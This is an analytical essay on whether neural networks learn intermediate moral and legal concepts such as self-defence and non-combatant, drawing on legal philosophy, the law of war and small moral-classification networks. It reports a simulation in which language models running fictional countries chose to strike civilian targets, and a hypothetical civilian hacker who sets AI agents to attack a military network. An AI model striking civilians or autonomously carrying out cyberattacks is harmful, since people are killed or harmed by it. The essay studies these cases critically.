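# Intermediate moral concepts such as "non-combatant" and "self-defence": can neural networks learn them in an explicit and reusable form?

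## What an intermediate moral concept does, and how to tell whether a network has one

An intermediate moral concept is a category that people infer from the facts of a case and then use to infer how to judge it. Calling a killing self-defence, for example, goes beyond a physical description such as "he fired twice", but is not yet a judgement of right or wrong. Someone who accepts that the killing was self-defence can still work out a good deal about what should happen to the killer. "Non-combatant", "promise" and "consent" work similarly. Legal philosophers have argued about what such terms mean since the early 1950s. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, learns by imitating the answers that people give, and it could in principle learn to give the right answers without forming the categories that people use to reach them.

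### From five facts to one concept, and on to several conclusions

Suppose that one person has killed another. Whether it was self-defence depends mainly on five facts:

- Threat: was the dead person attacking, or about to attack, without any right to?
- Imminence: would the harm have come at once, or only next week?
- Necessity: could the killer have stopped the attack with less force?
- Proportion: was the threatened harm grave enough to warrant deadly force?
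- Provocation: did the killer start the fight?

A killing is self-defence (S) when there was a threat (T), the harm was imminent (I), deadly force was necessary (N) and proportionate (P), and the killer had not provoked the attack (¬V). In symbols, S = T ∧ I ∧ N ∧ P ∧ ¬V. If a man comes at a woman with a knife in a locked room and she kills him by hitting him with a lamp, that is self-defence. It would not be if he had only threatened to come back with the knife next week, or had only tried to slap her. Real legal systems add complications, such as honest mistakes about a threat and duties to retreat, and some philosophers, the particularists, doubt that any fixed formula captures how such facts combine, but this simple version is enough to show the structure.

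Two of the five, necessity and proportion, are hardly bare facts, because people infer them from details such as the size of the room and the length of the knife. *Strata of intervenient concepts in normative systems* (Lindahl and Odelstad, 2008) describes legal concepts as a network with several intermediate layers between factual events and people's rights and duties. In a network like this, self-defence sits above smaller intermediate concepts such as necessity and proportion.

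Several conclusions follow from classifying the woman's act as self-defence. She did nothing impermissible, the state should not punish her, and she owes the man's family no compensation. A neighbour who heard the noise would have been allowed to help her. If the man had survived her first blow, he could not have claimed self-defence in hitting back.

These conclusions occur together in self-defence, and the full set distinguishes it from similar concepts. A man who kills under a psychotic delusion also escapes ordinary punishment in most legal systems. But nobody may help him do it, his victim may fight back, and in many places he still owes compensation. Anyone who learned about the two cases only from the criminal sentences would see "no punishment" for both and have little reason to separate them.

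### Ross's count, and whether the term means anything

The best-known account of what such a concept does comes from *Tû-Tû*, an essay by the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957. Ross invented a South Pacific people, the Noît-cif, among whom anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû" and must undergo a ceremony of purification. *On tû-tû* (Brożek, 2015) adds two more consequences, making such a person unfit for combat and unfit for hunting. The tribe then needs six rules, three linking the acts to being tû-tû and three linking being tû-tû to its consequences. Without the word, it would need nine, because each of the three acts would have to be linked separately to each of the three consequences.

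Ross mainly wanted to explain ownership. A person can come to own a thing by purchase, inheritance, prescription (long possession), execution of a debt, exchange or winning a bet. An owner may use the thing, sell it, lend it, alter it or destroy it. Linking each of the six grounds directly to each of the five consequences takes 6 × 5 = 30 rules, but only 6 + 5 = 11 are needed if the grounds make a person an "owner" and the consequences follow from being one. Lindahl and Odelstad (2006), in *Intermediate Concepts in Normative Systems*, generalised this to p grounds and n consequences, where the concept cuts p·n rules to p + n. They also noted that the Swedish philosopher Anders Wedberg published the same idea in the same year as Ross, possibly without either man knowing of the other.

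The number of rules saved is p·n − (p + n), which equals (p − 1)(n − 1) − 1. It grows quickly when there are many grounds (p) and many consequences (n), and there is no saving when there is only one of either. In the story as Ross first tells it, with three forbidden acts and a single ceremony, the word "tû-tû" adds a rule, making four instead of three. Engineers usually train a neural network on moral cases to give one answer per case, such as "wrong" or "permissible", so n = 1 and Ross's argument gives no reason to expect an intermediate concept. A network might still form one, since the count concerns written rules and a network stores its knowledge differently.

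Self-defence doesn't quite fit the count. Any one of Ross's grounds is enough to make someone an owner, whereas the five facts of self-defence must hold together, so they make up one ground with five parts. The same is true of a valid contract, Lindahl and Odelstad's example, which requires that the parties agreed, were sane when they did so, and used no force or deceit. Here the concept shortens the rules. Writing out all five conditions for each of five conclusions takes 25 conditions, while defining self-defence once and making it the condition for each conclusion takes ten. If a court later accepts a new situation as self-defence, it adds one rule and all five conclusions follow.

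Ross went further and argued that "tû-tû" refers to nothing, and that "ownership" is no different. If "tû-tû" means having done one of the forbidden acts, then the rule "whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû" only means that whoever eats the chief's food has done one of the forbidden acts, which is empty. If it means having to undergo purification, then the rule "whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification" is empty instead. If it means the consequence in the first rule and the act in the second, the two rules no longer connect, because the middle term of the inference has changed its meaning. Ross concluded that the word is "devoid of any meaning whatever" and useful only as a way of presenting rules.

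There are two good replies. Brożek's is that the argument applies to almost any word. Suppose lions, tigers and albino animals count as totem animals, and a norm requires people to worship totem animals by sacrifice. By Ross's reasoning, "totem animal" then refers to nothing, although Ross himself took it to refer to something. The same reasoning applies to "food" once there is a norm about sharing food. The argument therefore cannot show that legal terms differ from other words in lacking reference.

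The other reply, from Lindahl and Odelstad, is that a term can lack *independent* meaning without being meaningless. The meaning of "owner" consists in which facts lead to it and what follows from it. They made this exact with the intervenient, a condition that belongs neither to the descriptive conditions nor to the normative ones and that connects a weakest ground with a strongest consequence. The weakest ground is the least demanding set of facts that suffices for the concept, so any other sufficient set implies it. The strongest consequence is the one from which everything else the concept implies follows. For self-defence, the weakest ground is the five-part condition above, and the strongest consequence is all the conclusions combined. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor took a similar line in *Understanding and Applying Legal Concepts* (2009), where he argued that a legal system gives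 its concepts meaning by embedding them in norms. In a companion article, *Legal concepts as inferential nodes and ontological categories* (2009), he added that if one can rewrite a theory without a certain term and lose none of its other implications, this shows that there is more than one way to divide up the same subject, not that the term is meaningless.

I find no good answer to these replies in Ross's counting argument, which was about economy all along.

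His observation that people can do without the term still holds. A tribe with nine direct rules and a tribe with six rules and the word "tû-tû" send exactly the same people to the ceremony, so an observer who saw only the ceremonies could not tell which tribe was which. Likewise, however many correct verdicts a network gives, it may have the concept or only a long list of direct connections.

The two tribes differ when something new happens. Brożek imagined a man who kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. Elders who have the concept can ask whether this kind of act makes a person tû-tû, and would probably send him to be purified. Elders with only the direct rules would have to invent a new rule. Brożek made the same point about intellectual property, where a legislator can adapt the existing rules of ownership instead of starting from nothing. If a concept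 is useful in new cases and new tasks, those are the places to look for it in a network.

### What goes on inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its input is the case written as numbers, for instance 1 for each fact that holds and 0 for each that does not. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by one of the adjustable numbers, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. The units form layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's results as its input. The last layer gives the answer, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible the killing was.

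The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. Training uses labelled examples, which are cases paired with a human's answer. For each example, the training program measures the error E between the network's answer and the human's. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight w would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The new weight is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of these steps, the network's answers come to match the labels. The procedure makes no explicit use of the concept of self-defence unless someone has included it among the labels.

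How many examples a network needs depends on how much it has to generalise. Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 32 ways, only one of which is self-defence, so a network could memorise all of them. Twenty such facts can combine in over a million ways. No one will label them all, so the network has to get most cases right by generalising from the few it has seen.

A network's hidden state is the set of numbers it holds at an inner layer while it processes a case. For example, a toy network might take the five facts and a sixth, whether the dead man held a weapon, and have an inner layer of just two units. The first unit computes T + I + N + P − V, and the second copies the weapon fact. For the woman with the lamp, the hidden state is (4, 1). For a killer whose victim had a knife but threatened to use it next week, so that the harm was not imminent and could have been averted by milder means,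 it is (2, 1). The first number is 4 when the killing was self-defence and 3 or less otherwise.

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and a longer list fixes a point in a space with more dimensions. A hidden state in a large language model is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which a concept appears to vary. In the toy network, self-defence varies along the first axis. In real networks, many units usually change together along the line. One simple way to find it is to average the hidden states of the self-defence cases, average those of the other cases, and draw the line from one average to the other.

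A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a network's hidden states. They keep the network's weights fixed, record its hidden state h for a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and label which cases are self-defence. They then fit weights u and a threshold c so that u·h exceeds c when the concept applies, and test the probe on cases not used to fit it. For the toy network, u = (1, 0) and c = 3.5 classify every case correctly.

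A probe can score perfectly even if the network has not learned the concept. In the toy case, the sum T + I + N + P − V is so simple that a probe could compute it from the bare facts, without the network. A good score is therefore weak evidence until researchers show that the same probe does worse on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Also, if every permissible killing in the test set was self-defence, a probe for self-defence may only be detecting permissibility. Researchers can test for this by including permissible killings of another kind, such as a soldier's killing of an enemy combatant in battle, and checking whether the probe distinguishes them from self-defence.

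A network may instead learn a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies the concept in the training data but need not accompany it elsewhere. If the attacker held a weapon in all the self-defence cases and in none of the others, the presence of a weapon predicts the human answers as well as self-defence does, and is easier to compute. Only cases where the two differ, such as self-defence against an attacker who strangles with his bare hands, will show which one the network has learned.

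### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

A network may contain a concept but be able to use it for only one purpose. In *The Cognizer's Innards*, the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1993) distinguished knowledge that is *in* a system from knowledge that is available *to* it. A beginner who has learned a piano piece by rote may play it without a mistake but be unable to start from the middle. The player has learned the order of the notes but cannot take it apart, describe it or use a piece of it elsewhere. With more practice this often changes. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith propose that the mind recodes what it can already do in a form that other parts of the mind can use, a process they call representational redescription. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, a commentary on their paper, quoted their description of a mind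 that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented."

The distinction matters when interpreting a probe. A researcher who uses one to find self-defence in a network's hidden states has learned something about the network, but hasn't shown that the rest of the network can use that information.

In a commentary on Karmiloff-Smith's book *Beyond Modularity* (1992), Carassa and Tirassa objected that redescription concerns how a system uses its knowledge rather than how it represents it. They may well be right, but that would be only a small problem here. Their objection is a reason to test whether a concept is available to a network more by what the network can do with it than by how the network stores it.

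We can therefore ask of any network whether a concept is present, used, explicit and reusable. The first two questions concern knowledge in the system, and the last two concern knowledge available to the system or to the people who study it.

| Question | How to test it | What a yes looks like for self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | Train a probe on hidden states and try it on new cases | The probe separates self-defence from other permissible killings, and does so better than a probe on the raw facts |
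| Is it used? | Change the hidden state along the concept's direction and watch the verdict | Moving a case towards self-defence turns "wrong" into "permissible" |
| Is it explicit? | Pick the concept out as a separate item and state it in words | The network, or a person studying it, can say which killings fall under the category and why |
| Is it reusable? | Set a new task and count the labelled examples it takes | A network trained on punishment learns about compensation from far fewer cases than a fresh one |

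A network can represent a concept without using it to reach a verdict. Suppose that the last layer of the toy network uses only the second unit, the one for the weapon. The probe still finds self-defence in the first unit with perfect accuracy, but raising that unit from 2 to 4 does not change the verdict, because nothing downstream depends on it. People can also understand a concept without using it. Sartor (2008), in *Legal Concepts*, distinguished understanding a legal concept from applying it to a particular legal system, which requires the further belief that its inferences hold there. Michael Dummett's example, which Lindahl and Odelstad discuss, is an old slur for Germans whose use licenses the inference that someone is cruel because he is German. One can know how the word works and refuse to make that inference. Similarly, a language model has read many people's uses of concepts that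 may play no part in its own verdicts.

A network can use a concept without the concept being explicit. Researchers may find a direction that shifts verdicts in the expected way and still not know what it stands for. It could be self-defence, sympathy for whoever was weaker, or a mixture with no English name. The probe's label does not settle this, because the researcher chose the label before looking. To state the concept, researchers have to find its boundaries by testing cases such as mistaken threats and excessive force.

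A concept can also be explicit without being reusable. Law students can recite the conditions of self-defence before they can use them to sort unfamiliar cases, and a language model can produce a textbook definition because its training text contained several. Researchers would still have to measure whether the definition helps the model decide who owes compensation. Reuse is possible without an explicit concept, too. Engineers routinely take the inner layers of one network and train a new output on top of them for a different task, and the new network often learns faster, although nobody has named anything in those layers.

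## "Non-combatant": a category that had to be introduced and revised

The law of war uses categories such as "combatant" and "civilian" to distinguish people an army may attack from those it must spare. Lawyers have revised these categories twice since the 1970s because new kinds of war involved people who did not fit them. A network that had learned an earlier version perfectly would still have misclassified those people.

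### Soldiers, civilians and people out of the fight

The first Geneva Convention, of 1864, dealt with wounded soldiers. Armies then met on battlefields with clear front lines, and civilians were mostly out of the way, as Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wrote in his foreword to Nils Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). Civilians became a main concern of the treaties only after new weapons had begun to kill them in large numbers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains a general definition of civilians.

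Under the Protocol, combatants are the members of a party's organised armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. They have a right to fight, so the enemy may kill them but may not punish them merely for fighting. If captured, they become prisoners of war. A civilian is anyone outside the armed forces and a few similar groups, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. The Protocol also forbids attacks on people *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. This group includes anyone who is in enemy hands, clearly wants to surrender, or is too badly wounded to defend himself.

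These legal categories don't match the everyday meaning of "non-combatant", which is roughly someone who isn't fighting. An army clerk asleep in his barracks isn't fighting, but he is a combatant and the enemy may lawfully bomb him. An army doctor is neither a combatant nor a civilian. A shopkeeper who fires on a patrol is fighting but legally remains a civilian. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so he loses that protection only temporarily.

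Calling someone a civilian has many legal consequences. No one may aim at him, an attacker must count his likely death when judging whether a strike nearby would be excessive, and neither side may use him as a shield. If he fights, a court may try him for it. By Ross's count of rules, a word with this many consequences is worth having. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it without ratifying and Israel never signed, though both accept the basic duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

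### The farmer who fights at night

Many wars now take place inside a single state, between a government and armed groups whose members often wear no uniform and appear on no official list. The standard puzzle is a man who farms by day and fights by night. If he is a civilian, soldiers may shoot him during a raid but must leave him alone between raids, however many he has joined. If he counts as a combatant because he belongs to the group, then its cooks and fundraisers may count too, and perhaps a cousin who lends it a barn. Applying the two categories more carefully does not help, because what matters is what the man regularly does for the group, and neither category takes account of that.

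Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 experts, and Melzer, its legal adviser, wrote the resulting Guidance. The Guidance introduced the category of continuous combat function, which applies to a person whose lasting role in an armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status*, a guide for people who record war deaths, explains that such a person is in much the same position as a soldier in a national army, whom the enemy may attack even when he is not fighting.

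The change is easy to write down. Let M mean that a person belongs to a state's armed forces (medics and chaplains aside), D(t) that he is taking a direct part in hostilities at time t, H(t) that he is out of the fight at time t, and K that he has a continuous combat function. The enemy may attack him at time t if:

- before 2009: (M ∨ D(t)) ∧ ¬H(t)
- under the Guidance: (M ∨ K ∨ D(t)) ∧ ¬H(t)

Unlike D, K does not lapse when he goes home in the morning. But the definition of K relies on D, and neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Protocols define "direct part", so the Guidance had to supply a test for that as well. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set out its three criteria, all of which must hold:

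- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
- Direct causation: the act brings about the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict or to hurt another.

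The farmer's case now depends on the factual question of whether fighting is his regular role. If it is, soldiers may attack him while he is ploughing. If he joined a single raid, they may attack him only during that raid.

A man who assembles parts for roadside bombs is harder to classify. A lawyer could argue it either way from the Protocol's wording alone, since without him there would be no bomb. Under the Guidance he takes no direct part, because the harm comes from planting and detonating the bomb. A lookout at an ambush does take a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. So a man who assembles bomb parts all week has better protection than the farmer. That is hard to accept, though a little less odd than it looks, because his workshop is still a military objective and he runs the risk of being inside when it is attacked.

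Suppose a civilian engineer marks the target for a drone strike from an office a thousand miles away. Marking a target hurts no one by itself, and before 2009 her distance from the battlefield might have counted in her favour. Melzer's main example of joint action is a drone team. Each member's work is an integral part of a particular strike, so every member takes a direct part in it.

The Guidance is not binding, and not all the experts agreed with it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which calls for weighing the circumstances of each case instead of applying one fixed test. Some states have preferred a different new category, the "unlawful combatant". The Guide to Humanitarian Law rejects this category on the ground that everyone is already either a civilian or a combatant, so adding another creates the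 legal gap it is supposed to fill. The continuous combat function, by contrast, is useful because it distinguishes a farmer who fights from a cook who doesn't.

### A hacker who launches an attack and walks away

Seventeen years later, Saito and colleagues imagine a hard case for the criteria. A civilian hacker tells a group of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics company, then leaves them to it. Over hours or days the agents choose which machines to attack, write the code and adapt to the defences. The harm is many steps away from anything the hacker did, and he isn't part of a joint operation, because the Guidance classifies people and he is the only person involved. By default he is classed with weapons researchers and financiers, although he picked an enemy target and had it attacked. It is also unclear when his participation would end,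 which matters because a civilian loses protection only while he takes part.

A mine, too, may kill long after the person who laid it has left, and the Guidance treats laying one as direct participation. Saito and colleagues answer that a mine carries out a decision that person already made, whereas the agents make new decisions after the launch. Saito and colleagues propose measuring how much the person launching the agents fixed in advance, on a five-level scale from a complete attack plan to only an objective.

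The scale is sensible, but their answer about the mine is not decisive. One could just as well call the launch the single causal step. They place their hacker at the fifth level, but he also named the organisation to attack, which arguably puts him at the fourth. They concede that nobody has yet documented such an attack by civilian hackers in the war in Ukraine. Still, two careful readers of the 2009 criteria can now disagree about the case, and the criteria don't settle it.

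### Status or responsibility

Some philosophers doubt that these are the right categories. The classic defence of them is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer argues that everyone starts with a right not to be killed, and that soldiers lose it by becoming dangerous to others. This applies to both sides, whatever the war is about, so soldiers are moral equals and may kill each other. Civilians pose no such danger and keep their right. For borderline cases, Walzer looks at what a person supplies. Munitions workers make what soldiers need to fight, so an enemy may attack them in the factory. People who produce food for the army keep their immunity because soldiers would need food anyway as human beings.

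Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) rejects the view that soldiers on opposing sides are morally equal. A bank guard who draws a gun on a robber becomes dangerous to him, but the robber gains no right to shoot the guard. Similarly, a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, and an invader who kills him wrongs him. McMahan argues that people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. A uniform is poor evidence of this responsibility. Many soldiers with a just cause are not liable, and a civilian who did a great deal to bring about an unjust war might be.

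Defenders of Walzer have a strong practical reply, which is that nearly all soldiers believe their cause is just and nobody can assess a stranger's moral responsibility across a battlefield. McMahan accepts much of this as a reason to keep the legal rules, since a law that let the just side attack responsible civilians would in practice let every side do it. He denies only that the rules describe who has lost the right to life. The two men could therefore give a court the same advice and still disagree about whether the invader wrongs the defending soldier by killing him. If followers of each labelled training examples for a network, they would label this killing differently even if they agreed on the facts.

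### Uniforms, rifles and what they stand for

A soldier cannot see another person's legal status and has to infer it from clothes, weapons and movements. In *Machine Learning, Morality and Law*, a set of lecture slides, the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that a machine cannot do the same, because computers detect only physical properties and moral concepts such as "legitimate target" do not reduce to them. At best, a programmer can give the machine a physical proxy, such as wearing a uniform and carrying a weapon. The machine follows the proxy even when it does not match the concept, so it will kill a civilian who is wearing an old army jacket and carrying a hunting rifle, and spare a fighter in jeans. Miller is arguing against the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who claimed that engineers could program the rules of war into a robot.

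One objection is that people use proxies too, and the law depends on their doing so. The Protocol keeps the proxy reliable by requiring combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, or at least to carry their weapons openly, and by forbidding them to exploit an enemy's trust by posing as civilians. Miller accepts that people use proxies, but says they treat them as rules of thumb, which they can drop when misled.

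That is a real difference between a person and a program with a fixed rule about uniforms. But it doesn't follow from the premise that a computer detects only physical properties, because a human eye receives only light. A person who sees that a man with a uniform and a rifle is surrendering has noticed his raised hands and has a category that makes them relevant. A network that takes in the whole scene may or may not have such a category, so Miller's claim that a machine *necessarily* tracks the proxy is too strong. Testing a given network on cases in which uniform and status differ would show whether it tracks the proxy, and networks trained on legal cases have failed tests of this kind.

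### Language models choose targets in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three language models in charge of fictional countries during an air war. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 days. Each day, every country sent messages and chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a railway station. The law has no such middle category; a station either is a military objective or is not. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten in each of three regions.

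| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about a sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries with three actions a day can take 252 actions over 14 days, so even LLaMA-3.1 used less than 2% of them to strike civilian targets. The strikes came mostly late in the war. Across all models, the share of days with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four days to 25.3% in the last five. The region made no detectable difference to civilian strikes, and the only statistically reliable difference between models in the number of strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

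Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that there were no human players for comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about the targets, since one list of civilian sites has a commercial airport where another has a school. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

The study is limited as a test of concepts mainly because the list already indicated which targets were civilian. Its entry for the refugee camp, for instance, mentioned extensive civilian harm, and a model that chose to bomb the camp may still have classified it correctly. The study therefore measured how willing the models were to attack civilians, and provides little evidence about whether they could recognise them. To test recognition, a researcher would have to describe a place only by its facts, such as who sleeps there and what the lorries deliver,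 and then change one fact at a time to see whether the model's answer changed.

### Lavender and the label "operative"

A system that learns from examples to pick out people gets its category from whoever labelled the examples. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) warned of systems that combine personal data from many sources to determine a person's status and whether he is a target. Yuval Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in April by the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army meant it to find members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Systems of this type, as The Conversation explained, learn a profile from features such as age, sex, movements and social contacts, all of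 which are proxies for membership, and then score people by how well they fit the profile.

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The claim is specific and plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person, and no outsider appears to have examined the data.

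The Israeli military disputes the reports. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Abraham's sources described human checks as short as 20 seconds, and Common Dreams, summarising the investigation, reported that officers mainly confirmed that the target was male.

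Even a careful human checker might not correct a loose label, because they may share the loose definition. The same problem affects the reported error rate of about 10%. The Inquirer's examples of errors are a man with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. If the people who measured the rate also classed a civil defence worker as an operative, they counted marking him as correct, and the true share of civilians among those marked was higher than 10%. A better argument in Miller's slides than the one about uniforms is that machine learning builds past moral decisions into the system, along with any mistakes in them. "Operative" in the loose sense means affiliation with an organisation, and Melzer's category was supposed to prevent armies from treating affiliation as enough to target someone.

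Suppose a team wanted to retrain such a system on the narrower category, and had 10,000 records that label both fighters and rescue workers "operative". If the network correctly classified the rescue workers as civilians, the training program would count this as an error and push the weights back towards the wrong answer. Another 10,000 records with the same labels would make this worse. Labels from careful lawyers of the 1990s wouldn't help either, because those lawyers had only the old categories to work with. They would have marked both the farmer and the cook as civilians when neither was fighting, and countless ways of separating the two fit those labels equally well.

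A network trained on the old labels may have learned to detect who carries weapons or who goes out at night, in which case the team might need far fewer new labels than if it started afresh. But somebody has to see that the old category is wrong and work out what should replace it. The ICRC did this by argument and published the result as ten recommendations with a commentary. An officer who reads them can tell the farmer from the cook without having seen a labelled example of either.

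## Small networks that classify killing and letting die

Some moral philosophers doubt that anyone could put morality as a whole into words, as the ICRC did with its new category. One of them, Jonathan Dancy, suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, examined the suggestion with a series of small networks that classify very short stories about Jack and Jill. In every story, one of them kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini explained in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics rather than to build ethical robots.

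### Whether right acts have anything in common

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) says that generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and that particularists deny this. Suppose a generalist believes that killing is wrong and then hears about the woman with the lamp. The obvious revision is that killing is wrong except in self-defence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses. A particularist expects the principle to need another exception, then another. On this view, we reach the verdict from the features of her case and add the principle afterwards.

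Dancy bases this mainly on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but it is no reason at all if you find out that he stole it from a library.

John McDowell made a related point about moral concepts. A blow, a joke and a well-timed silence can all be cruel. Someone who lacked the concept of cruelty and had only physical descriptions of these acts might see nothing they had in common, and so could not predict which other acts people would call cruel. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless in descriptive terms. If self-defence were shapeless, a network given only the bare facts of each case could learn only a list of cases.

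Using a word whose definition already includes the moral verdict does not solve the problem. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" is trivially true, and particularists can accept it. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023) uses this example to show that a genuine principle has to be substantive.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and largely understand one another. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, a learner would have nothing to apply to the next case. So there must be a pattern, even if no one can state it. This argument is convincing that some pattern exists, but less convincing that the pattern is descriptive. A child may learn "cruel" partly by coming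 to care about what cruelty does to people, and may then notice a similarity between cases that the physical facts alone would not reveal.

Dancy suggested networks as another answer. A network learns from examples and then classifies new cases, and its only rules, such as the one for adjusting weights, have nothing to do with morality.

A trained network is awkward evidence for Dancy, though, because it is a fixed calculation from descriptions to verdicts. If it classifies new cases correctly, the permissible acts among them share a descriptive property, namely whatever makes the calculation come out positive. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need little more than that. Dancy can still deny that the pattern amounts to a principle. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, separated these issues by asking whether a standard is "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough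 for a person to reason with consciously. His example of an unsurveyable standard was 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes long, though he suspected that even one volume would be too much.

### Eighteen phrases and 57 units

In every case, one person kills another or allows the other to die, and one or more motives and consequences may follow. The later networks have a vocabulary of two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. Guarini gave each of these 18 phrases its own code of eight numbers and labelled each case 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

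| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved | 1 |
| Jill allows Jack to die and is freed from an imposed burden | 1 |
| Jill kills Jack and is freed from an imposed burden | −1 |

The last two rows are based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). Thomson imagines that you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who needs the use of your kidneys for nine months and will die if you unplug yourself. She argues that if you may unplug yourself, a woman who is pregnant through rape may have an abortion. Guarini labels the two cases as someone would who accepts unplugging but rejects abortion because it is a killing. He takes no position on whether this view is right.

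The model is a simple recurrent network that processes a case one phrase at a time. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units, one output unit and 24 context units, which store a copy of the previous hidden state. If x(t) is the code of the current phrase and h(t) is the hidden state after it, then h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1)), where W and U are weights and f keeps each result within a fixed range. The hidden state after the last phrase therefore depends on the whole case, and the output unit computes the verdict from that state.

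Guarini trained such networks in two ways. In "straight" training, the target output stayed at zero until the case was complete. In "subcase" training, he also set targets for the unfinished case as it built up. Subcase training was always faster, and he could train some networks only this way. It also gives the network several labels per case, so the training drew on more human judgements than there were cases.

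Guarini trained the first network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 more. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, described it as relatively good at classifying the new cases but gave no percentage. The network could also acquire a bias for or against one sex unless the training set showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things, because with so few cases a name can easily become a proxy for the verdict. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, later compared two networks, only one of which was sensitive to the order in which it received information. The order-sensitive network had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise, so they argued that although order sensitivity is a flaw, the mechanism that produces it may be worth having.

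*Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) gives the fullest account of a single network, which Guarini trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. He gives no overall success rate, but reports that the network classified all 33 test cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and all 33 of allowing someone to die for the same reason as permissible. The training set contained only four of each.

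He also tested the network on new kinds of cases. Every training case had included a motive or a consequence, but when the input was only "Jack kills Jill", the output was "impermissible". When he replaced the action with a code that the network had never received and added freedom from an imposed burden, the output was "permissible". The first test may not have been new to the network, because every longer case about killing begins with someone killing someone, and subcase training may already have covered the bare killing. The unfamiliar code in the second test was not a true blank, because the 18 phrases share eight input units and their codes overlap.

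Omitting a phrase from training altogether causes a more basic problem. Guarini says that a network trained without any mention of autonomy would be unable to handle a case that mentioned it. The same should be true of self-defence. If no training case contained the phrase, training would never have set its contribution, and the network would classify a killing in self-defence by its other features plus whatever effect the unfamiliar code happened to have.

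### Permissible neighbours of an impermissible killing

Guarini then examined the hidden states of all 326 cases using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. He showed 14 of these directions in one picture by drawing each case as a cone and using the cone's position, width, height, tilt and colours to represent them.

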